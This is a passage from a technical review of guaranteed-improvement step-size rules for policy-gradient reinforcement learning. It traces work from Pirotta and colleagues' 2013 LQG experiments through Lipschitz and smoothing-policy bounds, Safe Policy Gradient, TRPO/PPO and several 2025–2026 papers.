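| REINFORCE | 500,000 | 75,345 | −0.4088 | 37.7 billion | −13.8 |
| PGT | 10,000 | 29,761 | −0.2176 | 298 million | −17.1 |
| PGT | 100,000 | 63,985 | −0.4013 | 6.4 billion | −13.9 |
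| PGT | 500,000 | 83,983 | −0.4558 | 42.0 billion | −13.5 |

PGT got closer to the optimum than REINFORCE at every batch size, as expected from its lower variance. With 10,000 trajectories per update, REINFORCE stopped almost where it had started. Pirotta and colleagues do not give the value of δ for these runs, so the confidence level for each update is unknown.

Pirotta, Restelli and Bascetta concluded that even large batches left errors too large for very high performance. This looks right for θ, since the best run stopped nearly a quarter short of the optimum. It is too harsh for the return, because the curve is so flat there that the same run came within about 2% of the best possible value. The main weakness is the number of trajectories needed. A machine that completed one trajectory per second would need about 1,330 years to complete 42 billion of them, all to tune a single parameter.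 Most of those trajectories also added little, since the largest PGT run used 141 times as many as the smallest and improved the return only from −17.1 to −13.5.

One reviewer asked for ordinary step-size heuristics in this second experiment too, but the published version has none. Papini and colleagues later provided a partial comparison. They started at θ = −0.55, close to the optimum, and used a constant step of 10⁻⁴ with 10,000 trajectories per update. At σ = 1, every update improved the policy until the run ended after a million trajectories. When they cut the batch to 1,000 trajectories, only 27% of the updates improved it. A reasonable step size can therefore fail when gradient estimates are noisy, but on this task 10,000 trajectories per update were enough to prevent that, a fiftieth of the largest batch in the 2013 test.

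### The reviewers' other objections

The most critical of the four reviewers praised the theory but called the LQG test a toy problem with one policy parameter. The reviewer also doubted that the results had any practical use, because the sampled runs had large errors. Another reviewer found the experiments somewhat disappointing because they did not show that the rule was better than the alternatives. Pirotta and colleagues answered that they wanted to check that an automatic step size makes policy gradients more robust, not to prove that their rule was superior. They agreed that someone who can run many quick simulations may tune the step by hand. They also accepted that their bounds were too loose for the method to get very close to the optimum, and named tighter bounds as the next task.

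Pirotta, Restelli and Bascetta (2015) partly answered the objection about toy problems in *Policy gradient in Lipschitz Markov Decision Processes*. They used the 2013 rule as a baseline on a simulated mass–spring–damper and on a ship-steering task, each with three policy parameters. They ran 500 episodes for each gradient estimate, far fewer than the Chebyshev formulas usually require. In the LQG example above, a PGT estimate from 500 trajectories has an error bound of about 21. The step size they give for the baseline is the formula for exact gradients, without the margins of Theorem 5.2, so the runs show how fast the rule learns on larger problems but do not test its high-probability guarantee.

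Two reviewers also asked for a comparison with expectation-maximisation methods such as PoWER, which have no step size to tune. A third noted that users of these methods still have to choose the amount of exploration. Users of the 2013 rule also have to do this, by setting σ. Pirotta and colleagues promised in their reply to add the comparison, but the published paper does not contain it. The 2015 article cites two of these methods in its introduction but compares its new step sizes only with the 2013 rule.

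## Safe-update methods after 2013

The 2013 rule produces short steps partly because it relies on few assumptions about the environment. A slightly different action may lead to a completely different state, so the penalty in the bound must cover that case. The Milan group first tried to lengthen the steps by making stronger assumptions.

### Smooth environments

In 2015, Pirotta and colleagues added the assumption that similar actions in similar states have similar consequences. Formally, this is a Lipschitz condition: if two state–action pairs are a distance x apart, the distributions of their next states are at most L_P·x apart, where L_P is a constant. A similar condition holds for the rewards. The distance between distributions is the Kantorovich distance, which is roughly how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. Two narrow bell curves side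 by side are close by this measure, but almost entirely different by the measure in the 2013 bound because they barely overlap.

The policy must also be Lipschitz, with a constant L_π that limits how fast it changes from state to state. As long as γL_P(1+L_π) is below 1, the slopes of J cannot change abruptly. Slope i changes by at most Lᵢ times the distance that the parameters move. For such functions, Armijo had already published a safe step size in 1966:

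α = 1/L, where L = √(L₁² + … + L_m²)

A step size of 1/L guarantees a gain of at least ‖∇J‖₂²/(2L). Pirotta, Restelli and Bascetta also derived two rules that use the constants L₁, …, L_m separately. One follows the gradient with a step size of ‖∇J‖₂/(L₁|∇₁J| + … + L_m|∇_mJ|), which is never smaller than 1/L. The other gives each parameter its own step size, so that parameters whose slopes are steep and change slowly move farther.

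They compared these rules with the 2013 rule on a version of the LQG problem in which the next state is A(s + a), so a smaller A means smoother dynamics. With a single parameter, the three new rules are identical. The new rules needed fewer updates than the 2013 rule in 22 of 27 settings. The table shows the average number of updates at γ = 0.9, with the Lipschitz rule first and the 2013 rule second.

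| σ | L_P = 0.3 | L_P = 0.5 | L_P = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25,676 / 114,164 | 36,294 / 103,176 | 65,605 / 66,381 |
| 0.75 | 9,643 / 33,195 | 9,281 / 23,089 | 14,167 / 13,086 |
| 1 | 3,546 / 11,273 | 2,788 / 6,409 | 4,652 / 4,216 |

The advantage disappears as L_P grows. In the original LQG problem, the next state is s + a plus noise, so L_P is 1. L_π is |θ|, so at γ = 0.9 the condition fails once θ falls below −0.11, well before it reaches the optimum at −0.59.

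On the mass–spring–damper, the two rules with separate constants learned faster than the 2013 rule in both configurations tested. The plain 1/L rule learned more slowly than the 2013 rule in one configuration and about as fast in the other.

In the ship-steering task, the 2013 rule outperformed all three Lipschitz rules on a 90-degree turn at 0.01 km/s. The turn required a large value for one parameter, which made the policy less smooth, raised the Lipschitz constants and shortened the steps. At half the speed, the dynamics were smoother and the Lipschitz rules again outperformed the 2013 rule.

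These guarantees assume an exact gradient, although the tests used estimates. The designer must also know the Lipschitz constants of the environment. For future work, Pirotta and colleagues suggested estimating these constants from data and combining both approaches by taking whichever step guarantees more improvement. Neither idea would have made the method fast on a real machine. By their figures, collecting the data for one gradient estimate on a physical mass–spring–damper would take 2,500 seconds, so the 30,000 updates in their plots would take about 2.4 years.

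### One parameter at a time

In 2017, Papini and colleagues kept the 2013 assumptions but gave each parameter its own step size, and chose the step sizes that maximise the guaranteed gain. The maximum comes from changing only the parameter with the steepest slope, with step size 1/(2c). The penalty depends on the total movement of all parameters added together, so a unit of movement adds the same penalty whichever parameter changes, but it produces the largest gain on the steepest slope.

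The guaranteed gain becomes ‖∇J‖∞²/(4c), where ‖∇J‖∞ is the largest absolute slope. This is never smaller than the 2013 guarantee. It is 25% larger for slopes of 3 and 4, and 30 times larger for one slope of 1 and a hundred slopes of 0.1.

The 2017 paper also made the batch size adaptive. Larger batches allow longer steps but require more trajectories, so the agent maximises the guaranteed gain per trajectory. If the estimation error shrinks like 1/√N, as it does under Chebyshev's inequality, the solution is a constant step of about 0.16/c, a third of the step for exact gradients. The agent then collects trajectories until the error is about 28% of the largest estimated slope. Unlike the 2013 rule, this one does not stop when an estimate is too noisy. However, a slope ten times flatter needs a hundred times as many trajectories, so updates near the optimum require very large batches.

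Papini and colleagues tested the method on the LQG problem with 30 million trajectories per run, less than a thousandth of the number in the largest 2013 run. With PGT and Chebyshev's inequality, the average return over a whole run improved from −11.84 at δ = 0.05 to −10.61 at δ = 0.95. Bernstein's inequality, which uses the measured variance of the gradient samples, raised it to −10.22. Replacing the theoretical range of these samples with the range observed so far raised it to −9.66, but is less rigorous. All these averages are higher than the paper's figure for the optimal policy, −13.2, so they must be on a different scale, and only the differences between them are informative.

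No update lowered performance even at δ = 0.95, where the error bound may fail 19 times out of 20, so the nominal confidence level is almost useless for estimating the real risk on this task. Papini and colleagues concluded that users can set δ high to learn faster.

### Smoothing policies

All the bounds based on the 2013 formula need a Gaussian policy and a bounded action space. In 2019, Papini and colleagues removed both restrictions by bounding the curvature of J directly. They call a class of policies smoothing if three averages stay below fixed limits in every state and for all parameters:

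- ξ₁ limits the average length of the vector ∇log π(a|s,θ).
- ξ₂ limits its average squared length.
- ξ₃ limits the average size of the matrix of second derivatives of log π(a|s,θ).

The averages run over the policy's own actions, so actions far out in the tails count for little and the size of the action set drops out. For every smoothing policy, the gradient of J is Lipschitz with the smoothness constant

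L = R/(1−γ)² · ( 2γξ₁²/(1−γ) + ξ₂ + ξ₃ )

Here R is the largest absolute reward. If no feature vector is longer than M, a Gaussian policy with a linear mean and fixed σ has

L = 2M²R/(σ²(1−γ)²) · ( 1 + 2γ/(π(1−γ)) )

The result also covers softmax policies, another name for the Gibbs policies that Pirotta and colleagues had cut from their 2013 drafts. Their randomness depends on a temperature τ, and the constant is

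L = 2M²R/(τ²(1−γ)²) · ( 3 + 4γ/(1−γ) )

With an exact gradient, the step size that maximizes the guaranteed improvement is again α = 1/L, and that improvement is ‖∇J‖₂²/(2L). For the LQG values used earlier (R = 4, M = 2, γ = 0.9, σ = 1), L is about 21,500 and the step size is 4.6×10⁻⁵. The 2013 formula gives 5.1×10⁻⁵, so the more general theory does not allow a larger step on this problem.

The new step can be much longer when there are many parameters, because the penalty now contains the ordinary length of the gradient instead of the sum of the absolute values of its slopes. In the earlier example with 100 cells and equal slopes, it is roughly 100 times longer than the 2013 step. Neural networks remain difficult. In a two-layer network, the effect of a first-layer weight is proportional to the second-layer weights, so no fixed limit on that effect holds for all parameter values.

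With an estimated gradient ĝ whose error is at most e, the step becomes

α = (1/L) · (1 − e/‖ĝ‖₂)

and it guarantees a gain of (‖ĝ‖₂ − e)²/(2L). This formula is less cautious than its 2013 counterpart. In the earlier LQG example with an error of 0.5 and an estimated slope of −1, the 2013 margins cut the step to a ninth, while the new formula only halves it. The difference arises because the proof now describes an update along the estimate. The agent knows exactly how far it will move, so the penalty needs no margin for error and only the gain remains uncertain.

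In the 2022 journal version, Papini and colleagues describe this result as the first rigorous guarantee for updates along an estimated gradient, because the 2013 theorem assumes updates along the true gradient. The counterexample in the previous section supports this claim for policies with several parameters.

### From theory to a working algorithm

The resulting algorithm, Safe Policy Gradient (SPG), uses a constant step of 1/(2L) and collects trajectories until the error is at most half the length of the estimated gradient. In the 2019 version, the agent checked this condition after every trajectory but used an error bound that is valid only for a single check. An agent that checks repeatedly tends to stop when its estimate happens to be too large. Papini and colleagues corrected this error in 2022 by dividing the permitted failure probability among all possible stopping times.

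They also replaced Chebyshev's inequality with a bound in which the batch size grows with the logarithm of 1/δ instead of 1/δ itself. The new bound has much larger constants, so it helps only in long runs, where δ must be very small. For the LQG example with 20-step trajectories and an error of 0.5, it requires about 950 million trajectories at δ = 0.1, compared with 0.86 million under Chebyshev's inequality. At the δ needed to cover 10,000 updates with 95% probability, it requires 3.2 billion, compared with 17 billion under Chebyshev's inequality.

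The journal version also uses a sharper smoothness constant that Yuan and colleagues derived in 2021:

L⋆ = R(ξ₂ + ξ₃)/(1−γ)²

This removes one factor of 1/(1−γ). In the LQG problem with γ = 0.95 and σ = 1, the exact-gradient step 1/L⋆ is 7.8×10⁻⁵. That is eleven times the simplified 2013 step and close to 10⁻⁴, the best hand-picked constant in the 2013 test, so the guarantee slows learning only slightly on this task when the gradient is known. Most of the remaining slowdown comes from estimating the gradient.

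Papini and colleagues compared SPG with the 2017 method on a small linear-quadratic task, with an overall failure probability of 5%. Performance rose steadily with both methods, but SPG learned faster, taking steps more than 100 times longer in most updates. Doubling SPG's step to 1/L⋆ sped up learning at first, but the original step gave a higher final return.

Their other test was cart-pole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. For this they relaxed the guarantee to a "milestone constraint", which requires performance to stay above a chosen fraction of the best level so far. They tried fractions of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, so even the strictest version allowed the return to drop by up to 60%. They acknowledge that strict monotonic improvement makes learning slow even on small problems.

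### Changing the amount of randomness

None of these guarantees covers an agent that also adjusts σ. Papini, Battistello and Restelli (2020) addressed this for Gaussian policies in *Balancing Learning Speed and Stability in Policy Gradient via Adaptive Exploration*. They designed a separate objective for the policy's variance that accounts for its effects on both learning speed and the quality of the final policy. They also developed a way to optimise this objective that still guarantees stable improvement in performance.

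*Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (2024) notes that users commonly learn the policy's variance by gradient ascent, along with all the other parameters. This is simpler than using a safe-update method, but less safe. The paper also notes that existing guarantees on how much data learning needs no longer hold when the variance changes over time.

### Trust regions and clipping

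Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), which Schulman and colleagues published in 2015, starts from a similar inequality for two arbitrary policies. Adapted to the notation used here by Papini and colleagues, it reads

gain ≥ Ā/(1−γ) − 2γR/(1−γ)³ · D_max

Ā is the average advantage of the new policy in the states the old one visits, and D_max is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies in any state. Schulman and colleagues found that the theoretical penalty would make the steps very small. TRPO therefore drops the penalty and maximises an estimate of Ā while keeping the average divergence below a chosen limit. The average is much easier to estimate from recorded states than the maximum over all states.

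With a typical limit of 0.01, the steps are far too long for the inequality to guarantee improvement. At γ = 0.99, a divergence of 0.01 in every state gives a penalty of 19,800R, while no policy's return can exceed 100R. The constraint may still prevent most harmful updates, but this does not follow from the theorem.

Schulman and colleagues published Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) in 2017, aiming to keep most of TRPO's reliability in a simpler algorithm that needs only ordinary gradient steps. For each recorded action, PPO computes the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. Once this ratio leaves a narrow interval around 1 in the favourable direction, moving it farther does not improve the objective. This removes an incentive for large policy changes but does not prevent them.

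In 2019, Papini and colleagues called TRPO very efficient but wrote that it "cannot be considered safe", and they described PPO as even further from its origins in safe learning. They are right by the standard of monotonic improvement. However, they concede in the journal version that a computable worst-case form of TRPO's inequality would look much like the 2013 bound. TRPO could therefore have kept the guarantee only by accepting the small steps that such a bound requires.

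### Estimating the new policy's performance

Another way to avoid worst-case constants is to estimate from recorded data how well a new policy would do. High Confidence Policy Improvement, by Thomas and colleagues, splits the recorded trajectories into two sets. It uses one to pick a candidate policy and the other to compute a lower confidence limit on the candidate's return. If the limit is below a performance floor chosen by the user, the agent keeps its old policy. The candidate can be far from the old policy because the algorithm tests its estimated return, not the size of the step.

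The old policy produced the data, so the test weights each trajectory by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. If the new policy makes each of 20 actions 1.2 times as likely, the trajectory gets a weight of about 38. A few trajectories can then dominate the estimate, and the confidence limit becomes too loose for the test to approve any new policy.

Paul, Kurin and Whiteson used the same kind of estimate in 2019 to choose settings such as the step size during learning. Papini and colleagues decided against using it in SPG because it would add considerable variance. Choosing the candidate policy with the best estimate also does not guarantee an improvement over the current policy.

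Boris Polyak's step size, from 1969, gives up the guarantee in exchange for much greater adaptability:

α = (J* − J(θ)) / ‖∇J(θ)‖₂²

Polyak's step size depends on J*, the best possible performance. In the LQG problem with γ = 0.9 and σ = 1, without limits on states and actions, it is 5.0×10⁻⁵ at θ = 0 but 0.014 at θ = −0.5. The curvature near the optimum thus permits step sizes hundreds of times larger than at the start, which a rule with one constant for all policies cannot use. But the agent must know or guess J*. Even for objectives with a single smooth peak, Polyak's theory guarantees only that the parameters get closer to the optimum, not that every update raises performance.

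### Work from 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers extend the 1/L rule to new problems. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) treats risk separately from reward, unlike the 2013 definition of safety. When the return and risk gradients conflict, the agent projects its update onto a direction that raises the return and lowers the risk. If both gradients are Lipschitz, one step size guarantees both effects however strongly the gradients conflict, although a stronger conflict makes the improvement smaller.

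*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) applies the same reasoning to post-training, the stage in which developers refine a language model after its initial training. With exact gradients and a step size α of at most 1/L, each update improves performance by at least (α/2)‖∇J‖₂², and the average distance from the best performance shrinks in proportion to 1/T over T updates. The analysis uses the same inequality as Papini and colleagues did in 2019.

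Other rules lengthen the step as learning proceeds. *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (2026) studies tasks where the agent maximises its long-run average reward and can get stuck in one of several separate regions. Its adaptive rule multiplies the step size by at least C/(C−1) at every update, which multiplies the bound on the remaining gap by 1 − 1/C. With C = 10, the step size grows by at least 11% and the bound falls by 10% each time. The rule requires knowing C in advance. A constant step size does not, but it converges more slowly.

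Guaranteeing improvement is harder when the value function is learned. *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why its method, in which the agent learns a model of its environment, cannot guarantee monotonic improvement. The estimated advantage would have to exceed twice the largest error for any state and action, and the method has no reliable limit on that error. In 2025, Eshwar and colleagues proposed a partial remedy that prevents the value estimates from exceeding the true return or falling between updates. The estimates then provide a lower bound on the return that never decreases, although the return itself may still fluctuate above it.

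*Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) proposes CAPO, a method for language models that learn to reason. CAPO predicts the gain from each candidate update using the gradient and curvature of J, and separately predicts the change in the policy. An update is guaranteed to improve J if the predicted gain is at least C√δ_F, where δ_F limits the policy change, measured as a divergence, and C is a constant that depends on the problem. This condition is harder to meet than the 2013 one. The 2013 penalty shrinks with the square of the step, so a short enough step always meets the condition. In CAPO, the square root of the divergence and the predicted gain both shrink in proportion to the step, so shortening the step may not help.

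The proof also assumes a limit on the length of every update. The CAPO paper calls this assumption standard in practice, because learning rates, clipping or trust-region constraints already keep updates short. Users normally set these limits by experiment, not from a lower bound on performance.
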